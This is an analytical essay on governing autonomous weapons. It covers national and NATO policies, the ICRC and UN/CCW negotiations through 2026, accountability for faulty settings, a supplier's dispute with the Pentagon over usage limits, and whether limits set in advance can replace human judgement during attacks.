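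NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use require AI applications to have explicit, well-defined use cases and to be tested and assured within them. The alliance leaves most legal duties to its members, whose obligations differ. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the UK to review new weapons, while the United States reviews them under its own policy. In a joint operation, each ally's forces must follow their own national rules, so a system that one member has cleared may be unavailable to an officer from another. Planners therefore need to know which ally will activate a weapon.

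The US directive is more specific than these policies about which officials must approve a weapon and when they must approve it again. The British directive is more useful for defining operating conditions. A team could use both by attaching an approved ODD to each senior approval, which would make it much easier to tell whether a later version of the weapon had gone outside that ODD.

### Proposals for international limits

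The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to agree on stricter limits. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. For all others, it recommends limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and using the weapons only where civilians are absent. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

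The ICRC treats people differently from objects partly for legal reasons. A military radar is a lawful target by its nature, but a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once, and software may not recognise this. The ICRC's rule would still allow an attack on a tank with people inside, because the weapon targets the vehicle. This answers an objection that opponents of a complete ban could raise, that people are sometimes inside clearly military objects.

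The UN expert group's December 2025 draft includes much of this in weaker form. Under the draft, states should limit targets, time, area and the number of engagements, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use. They should also restrict these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. The draft uses "should" for these measures, but it prohibits weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

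Under the draft's description, a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention is autonomous even if a person set the target parameters, such as the kind of target to look for. A state therefore couldn't cite that input to argue that its weapon isn't autonomous.

The expert group's negotiations ended on the night of 4 September 2026, when the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). The UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026) shows another version of the draft in June and further changes up to 3 September. The text the states accepted may therefore differ from the December 2025 wording.

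The agreed text also left room for different readings. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its view that references to human control and judgement neither create new legal standards nor require constant direct control at every stage of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. A state that reads the text as Turkey does could accept it without changing how it sets up its weapons.

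States at the CCW's Review Conference in November disagreed mainly over whether to make the limits binding. bdnews24 (2026) had reported in March that Russia and the United States were among the states that consider existing law sufficient. Others wanted new rules because they see gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

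The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the mandate lets the experts recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

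The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Even if the experts keep to their schedule, states may not have a finished text before late 2028. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Until then, the limits on targets, time and area come from existing law and each state's policy.

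### Who decides what?

National policies divide these decisions among many people. The table gives a typical division for the munition, although titles and powers differ between forces.

| Role | Decides | Should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the software recognises and the conditions it is designed for | Whether its test results are good enough |
| Integrator | How the weapon connects to maps, radios and other systems, and many default values | Whether those connections change the approved ODD |
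| Tester | Which conditions the evidence supports | How much risk the force should accept |
| Legal adviser | What advice to give on the weapon and on particular attacks | Whether to attack |
| Commander | The area, time and other mission parameters | To use values outside the approval |
| Operator | When to activate or stop the weapon, within orders | To widen the area or extend the time |

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, argue that discussions of military AI neglect integrators, the people who connect developers with users and fit a system into an existing organisation. To do this well, integrators have to understand how both groups work. The paper concerns decisions about whether to use military force at all, but the same problem arises with individual weapons.

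Suppose the munition's developers store every time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and explain this in the manual. An integrator connects the munition to a headquarters map that shows local time, and forgets to convert between them. The combination works in tests on a British range in winter, when local time is the same as UTC. Months later, in a country three hours ahead of UTC, a commander orders a search from 04:00 to 04:20 local time, when the road beside the radar is empty. The munition searches from 07:00 to 07:20 local time, when people are driving to work.

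A table of permitted values would not catch this error, because both times are valid. The integrator needed somebody to review the connection between the two systems, each of which worked properly. The operator could have caught the error if the screen had shown the start time as "in two hours" or "in five hours", but an integrator usually designs the screen too.

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international expert group that the Dutch government initiated, also considers a system's whole life in *Responsible by Design* (2025). It argues for building in responsibility throughout that life instead of leaving it to the person who finally uses the system. For intent, this would mean recording what the developers designed the munition to do and comparing each later use with that purpose. The developers' assumptions about time zones, for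 example, can remain in the software for 20 years, much longer than a commander's intent, which may last a day.

### Who answers when a setting causes harm?

If the munition kills commuters, the state that used it is responsible under international law for its armed forces' actions. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation, and it can't avoid this by blaming the software. The UN expert group takes the same view in its draft, which also calls for effective internal investigations. But state responsibility doesn't determine who should face discipline or trial, and an accident that happened despite every feasible precaution may not be a violation.

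Criminal liability usually requires a guilty state of mind. The commander meant to attack a military radar at a quiet hour, so a prosecutor would struggle to show an intention to harm civilians. The integrator did not know about the attack. This is one of the accountability gaps that concern supporters of new rules. Opponents can point out that soldiers also made honest mistakes before AI, and that military discipline, civil claims and compensation exist partly for such cases.

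After the first incident, however, a commander who receives a report that the last munition arrived three hours late and launches another without checking knowingly takes a risk. Commanders can also be responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew about, or had information about, and failed to prevent. That doctrine would be hard to apply directly to a machine, which can't commit a crime, but it could apply if a subordinate knowingly used the faulty setting.

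US suppliers may have some protection from liability for design defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A detailed ODD could therefore help a supplier show what the government accepted, but failing to warn of a known danger could weaken that defence.

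An investigator can assign responsibility only if the records show who chose each value. For the late munition, the records need to include the commander's original order, the time value the map sent, the time value the munition received, and the approval for the software that connected the map to the munition. Without the two time values, the investigator might conclude that the commander had ordered an attack during the morning traffic.

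### When the supplier sets limits

Companies that supply AI models often restrict how customers may use them. If S is the set of uses a supplier permits, the earlier formula for permitted behaviour becomes

P = D ∩ L ∩ M ∩ S

A supplier can write its limits on use into a contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or do both. A commander may discover a trained refusal only during an operation, so testers have to look for refusals beforehand. Contract terms are easier to read but rely on people to follow them.

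Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon over such limits in early 2026. It had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people within the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

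Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

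Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a company setting such limits, because elected governments and their commanders answer for military operations. They also didn't want to negotiate the meaning of a clause with a supplier during a crisis. Armed forces don't normally accept such restrictions from the makers of aircraft or shells.

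If the Pentagon was right that it would never use the model in these ways, the two exceptions would have removed nothing from P, and Anthropic could fairly ask why the department wouldn't accept them. But the department could object to giving a company a say in what counts as "fully autonomous". Anthropic had reason not to rely on current policy, because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress. The president told the Pentagon to update that policy a few months later.

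The two exceptions also depend on different kinds of knowledge. Reliability concerns D, and the supplier may know more than the customer about how its model fails. That supports giving the supplier a duty to warn, and perhaps a right to refuse a use it considers unsafe. Surveillance mainly concerns what L ought to be, on which a company has no special authority, although it may still decline to sell its product for a purpose it rejects.

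The talks failed, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

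OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks failed. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but the contract language it published cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date. OpenAI said this would hold the department to that version even if the policy later changed. If a court accepted that reading, the 2023 directive could continue to limit the use of OpenAI's models after the Pentagon had replaced it for everything else.

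A force that drops a supplier also has to replace the model, a much larger change than a normal software update. The new model may accept the same prompts and fill in the same forms but make different mistakes, so the old test results no longer support the approved ODD. Testers would have to repeat much of their work, and lawyers would have to re-examine any legal review that relied on those results before the unit used the replacement.

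## Can limits set in advance replace human judgement during an operation?

Navies already rely on preset limits for some attacks, because a gun that defends a ship against missiles may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot. The dispute is over how far forces can extend this practice. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions usually share: operators with training and clear information, the ability to intervene in time, predictable system behaviour, and somebody accountable for the system. Limits set in advance can support three of these, but they can't give anyone the power to intervene once an attack is under way.

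### The case for command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant human control fails in the conditions where armed forces most need autonomous systems. An operator can intervene only through a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If a force requires that link, the enemy can use jamming to decide where the force's machines work. Overseeing every action also limits the machine to the operator's pace, so the force loses much of the speed it wanted.

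Suppose 20 drones are searching for rocket launchers when jamming cuts their links. If they need constant human control, they have to stop. Hepworth and colleagues describe an alternative, "meaningful human command", in which the drones continue within the purpose, limits and reporting conditions that the commander gave them. Commanders already treat people this way. A patrol that loses radio contact carries on with its task, and its commander is still considered to be in command.

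On this view, a person remains responsible even if nobody is watching the screen. People chose to develop, test and deploy the system, and armed forces already have rules for holding a chain of command to account. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, makes the related suggestion that command responsibility should be the model for defining meaningful human control, and quotes the view that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders".

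The best argument that limits set in advance can replace human judgement during an operation is that people often judge better beforehand. The day before, a commander can consult lawyers, study maps and change their mind, which is rarely possible during an attack.

Hepworth and colleagues want developers to shape a machine's choices with constraints and preferences rather than try to predict everything it will do, which they accept may be impossible. Their example is a fictional evacuation that involves no decision to use force. Critics argue that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack has no basis for approving the attack.

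### How an advance control directive would work

Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers a more detailed way to approve actions beforehand in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*. She borrows the idea from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive setting out which treatments doctors should give or withhold if they later can't decide for themselves. An advance control directive would set out what a machine may do when its commander can't decide because the machine is out of contact, acts too fast, acts too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or is one of too many machines to follow.

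Devitt quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that a person deciding to use lethal force needs "sufficient time to be deliberative". Asaro was making a case about banning autonomous weapons. Devitt answers that commanders can find this time by deliberating earlier.

The team drawing up the directive would include the commander, legal advisers, engineers, and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would work through possible events in a simulator that can slow down or speed up time. In one of Devitt's less controversial examples, a smart torpedo is sent to disable a ship. The team could stretch the last 40 seconds of its approach over an hour and discuss what the torpedo should do if a ferry passes behind the target. For an undersea vehicle on a month's patrol, they could compress the whole voyage into an afternoon. They could also test the plan with corrupted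 sensor data or delayed messages.

The finished document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, its permitted missions and settings, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also cover legal duties, safety, damaged equipment, record-keeping and who is responsible for what. In effect, it would combine the ODD, the commander's intent and the mission parameters in one signed document. Devitt also wants commanders to consider inaction, such as whether a vessel on a secret patrol should stay hidden or reveal itself to help people on a stranded boat.

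The commander who leads this work would sign the directive and would need to know the torpedo in detail. More senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points, and Devitt suggests they might accept ultimate responsibility. During the operation, the torpedo would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and take only the actions authorised for them. It would also need a default action, such as turning away, for events the team hadn't imagined. It would record its actions and send the record once contact was restored, so that the team could improve the next directive.

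Devitt holds the manufacturer responsible for a system's built-in functions and the commander responsible for the behaviour they authorise. Soldiers near the machine may have a duty to watch it and step in. But she holds a commander morally responsible only if they chose freely, had the relevant facts and were capable of judging them. If the staff left the ferry timetable out of the simulation, the commander would be less responsible for what they authorised, just as a patient's consent carries less weight if the doctor concealed a risk.

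Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover what later happens. She argues that machines are different because developers can restrict them to a few well-understood functions, and because a machine won't change its mind.

Two differences weaken the comparison further. A doctor or relative interprets a patient's directive at the bedside, but nobody is with the torpedo to interpret its directive. A patient also accepts risks to their own body, whereas the ferry's passengers have not agreed to any risk. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and whether any particular weapon is justified. She argues that any such weapon a force does use should have a directive. That would make it easier to establish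 who is accountable for an attack, but it wouldn't make the attack lawful.

### The case for judgement at the time of attack

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal objection to replacing human judgement with limits set in advance. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when. The expected harm to civilians and the military advantage, which a proportionality judgement weighs against each other, can also change after activation.

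Suppose a drone is looking for a rocket launcher that threatens a relief column. At noon, destroying the launcher could save hundreds of soldiers. By three o'clock the column has passed, the launcher has run out of rockets and people are queuing for bread beside it. A limit on the number of people nearby might stop the attack, if the drone can count them, but its camera still shows the launcher and can't show that the main reason for the attack has gone.

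The philosopher Maciek Zając divides proportionality judgements into three components, one of which is the estimate of collateral damage, and reviews three ways in which autonomous weapons might comply with the proportionality principle. Software can probably help most with estimating collateral damage, since it can calculate a blast radius and count people. Military advantage is harder to program because it depends on what is happening elsewhere in the battle.

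Whether a person may be attacked can also depend on their motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who takes them to help the enemy loses that protection while doing so. A sensor may record the same movements in both cases. People can misjudge motives too, but they can ask questions, recognise a local smuggler or wait.

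The objection becomes stronger when machines pass work to each other. Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine to be able to divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. A commander might approve a search for launchers, one machine might divide the town into sectors, and another might choose a truck in one of them. Each machine could stay within its limits even though no person had considered an attack on that truck. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't predict to "blind firing".

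In the ICRC's view, advance instructions aren't sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after activation. A force also can't excuse a lack of supervision by saying that its weapon is too fast to supervise. If it could feasibly use another weapon that a person can stop, and this would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require it to do so. This reasoning is a weaker answer when the obstacle to supervision is jamming rather than speed. If jamming would cut off every remotely supervised weapon, the commander may have to choose between an autonomous attack, a crewed aircraft and no attack at all.

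### When can a commander foresee the effects?

Someone has to judge an attack, but not necessarily at the moment of firing. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* argues that the law of armed conflict requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, and that the open question is where. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons, but gives no grounds for a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

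The ICRC also accepts that a commander can make the necessary judgement at activation if the limits are strict enough. Its reasoning leads to a test:

preset limits suffice if the commander can judge every attack they permit to be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes

Limits on area, time and target type help because they reduce the number of different situations the commander has to judge.

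A ship's gun on the open sea can pass this test. Suppose it may fire only at objects within two kilometres that are approaching faster than 200 metres per second. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in under seven seconds, which leaves the crew too little time to discuss the decision usefully. Before switching the gun to automatic, the crew can check that no fishing boats are in range. Airliners fly too high to meet the conditions, and the ship's own helicopter flies too slowly. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could meet them, so the commander has to keep such aircraft away. Destroying an incoming missile protects the crew whatever else is happening in the battle, so the military advantage of doing so hardly changes from one minute to the next.

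The crew stays at the controls and can switch the gun off if a boat approaches. In a harbour, the same settings could be unsafe, because rounds that miss a missile might land among houses. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show how badly automated air defence can go wrong when many friendly aircraft are flying.

Suppose staff want to release drones over a town for four hours to destroy enemy supply vehicles. If the enemy has requisitioned civilian vans, a van is a lawful target only while it serves the enemy's military effort. It may carry ammunition at one o'clock and a family at two. A better camera might distinguish a van from a tank, but it won't always show what the van is carrying. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

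The commander would also have too much to consider. If staff divide the town into 50 blocks and the four hours into quarter-hours, there are 50 × 16 = 800 combinations of place and time, which would take more than 13 hours to judge at one minute each. Staff could group similar combinations, such as those covering an industrial estate at night, but grouping becomes unreliable near a school or market, where the number of people changes throughout the day.

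The commander also couldn't justify the search by its total value. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars may contribute to one attack on an air-defence system, so a commander can judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. But attacks on unrelated vehicles across a town are separate even if the same drones carry them out, so each needs enough military value to justify its own expected harm.

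The commander could shorten the mission to 20 minutes, restrict it to tanks and confine it to one bridge that observers can see. That might pass the test, although a tank beside a block of flats would still raise the problem of proportionality. The commander could instead let the drones search the whole town for four hours but require a person to approve each attack. If a drone lost its link, it would keep searching but hold its fire. This option keeps some of the benefit that Hepworth and colleagues want from delegation. It also fits a conclusion in ICRC (2019) that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and its surroundings.

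### Can anyone measure foreseeability?

The ICRC gives no numerical threshold for what is "reasonably foreseeable". *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes targeting law as open-textured, with a "reasonable commander" standard that leaves a wide margin for judgement. Commanders could therefore disagree about whether they can foresee the effects in a particular town.

A force could partly test how well commanders foresee what their drones will attack. Before a practice mission, the commander would write down what the drones might attack and who would be nearby. The drones would then fly unarmed and record what they would have attacked. Sixty missions without a surprise would be encouraging, but the true rate of surprises could still be nearly 5%, even if the missions were independent and resembled real operations. The force would also have to decide how many surprises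 it could accept, because the test would only help estimate how often they happen.

A surprise doesn't automatically make a commander's decision unlawful. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, explains that investigators judge a commander on the information available at the time. But a commander whose forecasts failed in ten of the last 60 practice missions would have good reason to doubt the next forecast.

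The history of landmines shows that limits can look sufficient in a treaty and still leave too many people exposed. The ICRC treats a mine that explodes on contact as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because its victim triggers it without any further human decision. States agreed on restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. In 1997, most states concluded that such restrictions weren't enough and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. This history doesn't prove that limits on drones would fail, since a drone with a camera and a time limit can be far more selective than a mine.

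### Is a machine like a human subordinate?

The law gives some support to the comparison with delegation. The Völkerrechtsblog post explains that the commander who authorises an attack, rather than the soldier who carries it out, is responsible for the proportionality analysis. People also misunderstand their orders, as Shattuck's experiment with US Army battalions showed.

The ICRC says that people who carry out an attack must also determine whether it is lawful. If a soldier sees children climb out of a truck, an earlier approval doesn't entitle them to fire. An autonomous weapon removes this second human check unless somebody is supervising it. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* argues that autonomous weapons remain weapons even when people describe them in human terms.

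Supporters of advance limits face a dilemma over how much freedom to give a machine. Delegation to people works partly because they can depart from a plan that no longer makes sense. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. A machine with a very detailed directive is easier to predict but has the same weakness as that plan. If the commander gives it more freedom, it behaves more like a capable subordinate, but its attacks become harder to foresee.

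It may be fairer to compare an unsupervised drone to an artillery shell than to a soldier. Nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, so if it flies for 40 seconds, the commander's judgement has to remain valid for 40 seconds. If the drone flies a four-hour mission, the judgement has to remain valid 360 times as long.

### Do people judge better under time pressure?

Human approval during an operation may add less than critics hope. The Cove describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI system and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, 30 of which go to the legal officer. The commander didn't build the system, has never met the people behind the intelligence, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, but the commander spends the next six months wondering what standard they had applied.

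Even a well-trained commander may reason differently when using an AI system. The Cove cites the defence analyst Peter Layton, who argues that AI draws people's attention to what can be counted and encourages them to act. A policy note from HCSS (2025) warns that if decision-support systems guide more of the proportionality assessment in targeting, commanders may lose some of their own ability to make it, and that speed and scale could increase the harm to civilians.

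Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles gave mixed results, which suggest a weakness in human approval but don't show that preset limits would do better. The study compared people with and without time pressure, but didn't compare hurried people with limits that others had set beforehand.

In real accidents, it is hard to separate failures of preset limits from failures of human judgement. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, better classification criteria might have prevented the deaths, and so might a crew with more time and different training.

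A fairer test would use the same recorded situations for both methods. One group of officers would set limits the day before, and software would apply them. Another group would judge each situation live in 90 seconds. Legal experts would assess the decisions without knowing which method produced each one. The choice of situations would strongly affect the result, since preset limits should do well in situations the officers expected and people may do better in unexpected ones.

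Units can also improve the limits by learning from hurried decisions. The Cove proposes five questions for legal officers to consider before an AI-recommended strike. The last is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. If commanders keep giving the same answer, such as how old the traffic data are, staff can have the tool show it with every recommendation, or set a limit that blocks recommendations based on old data.
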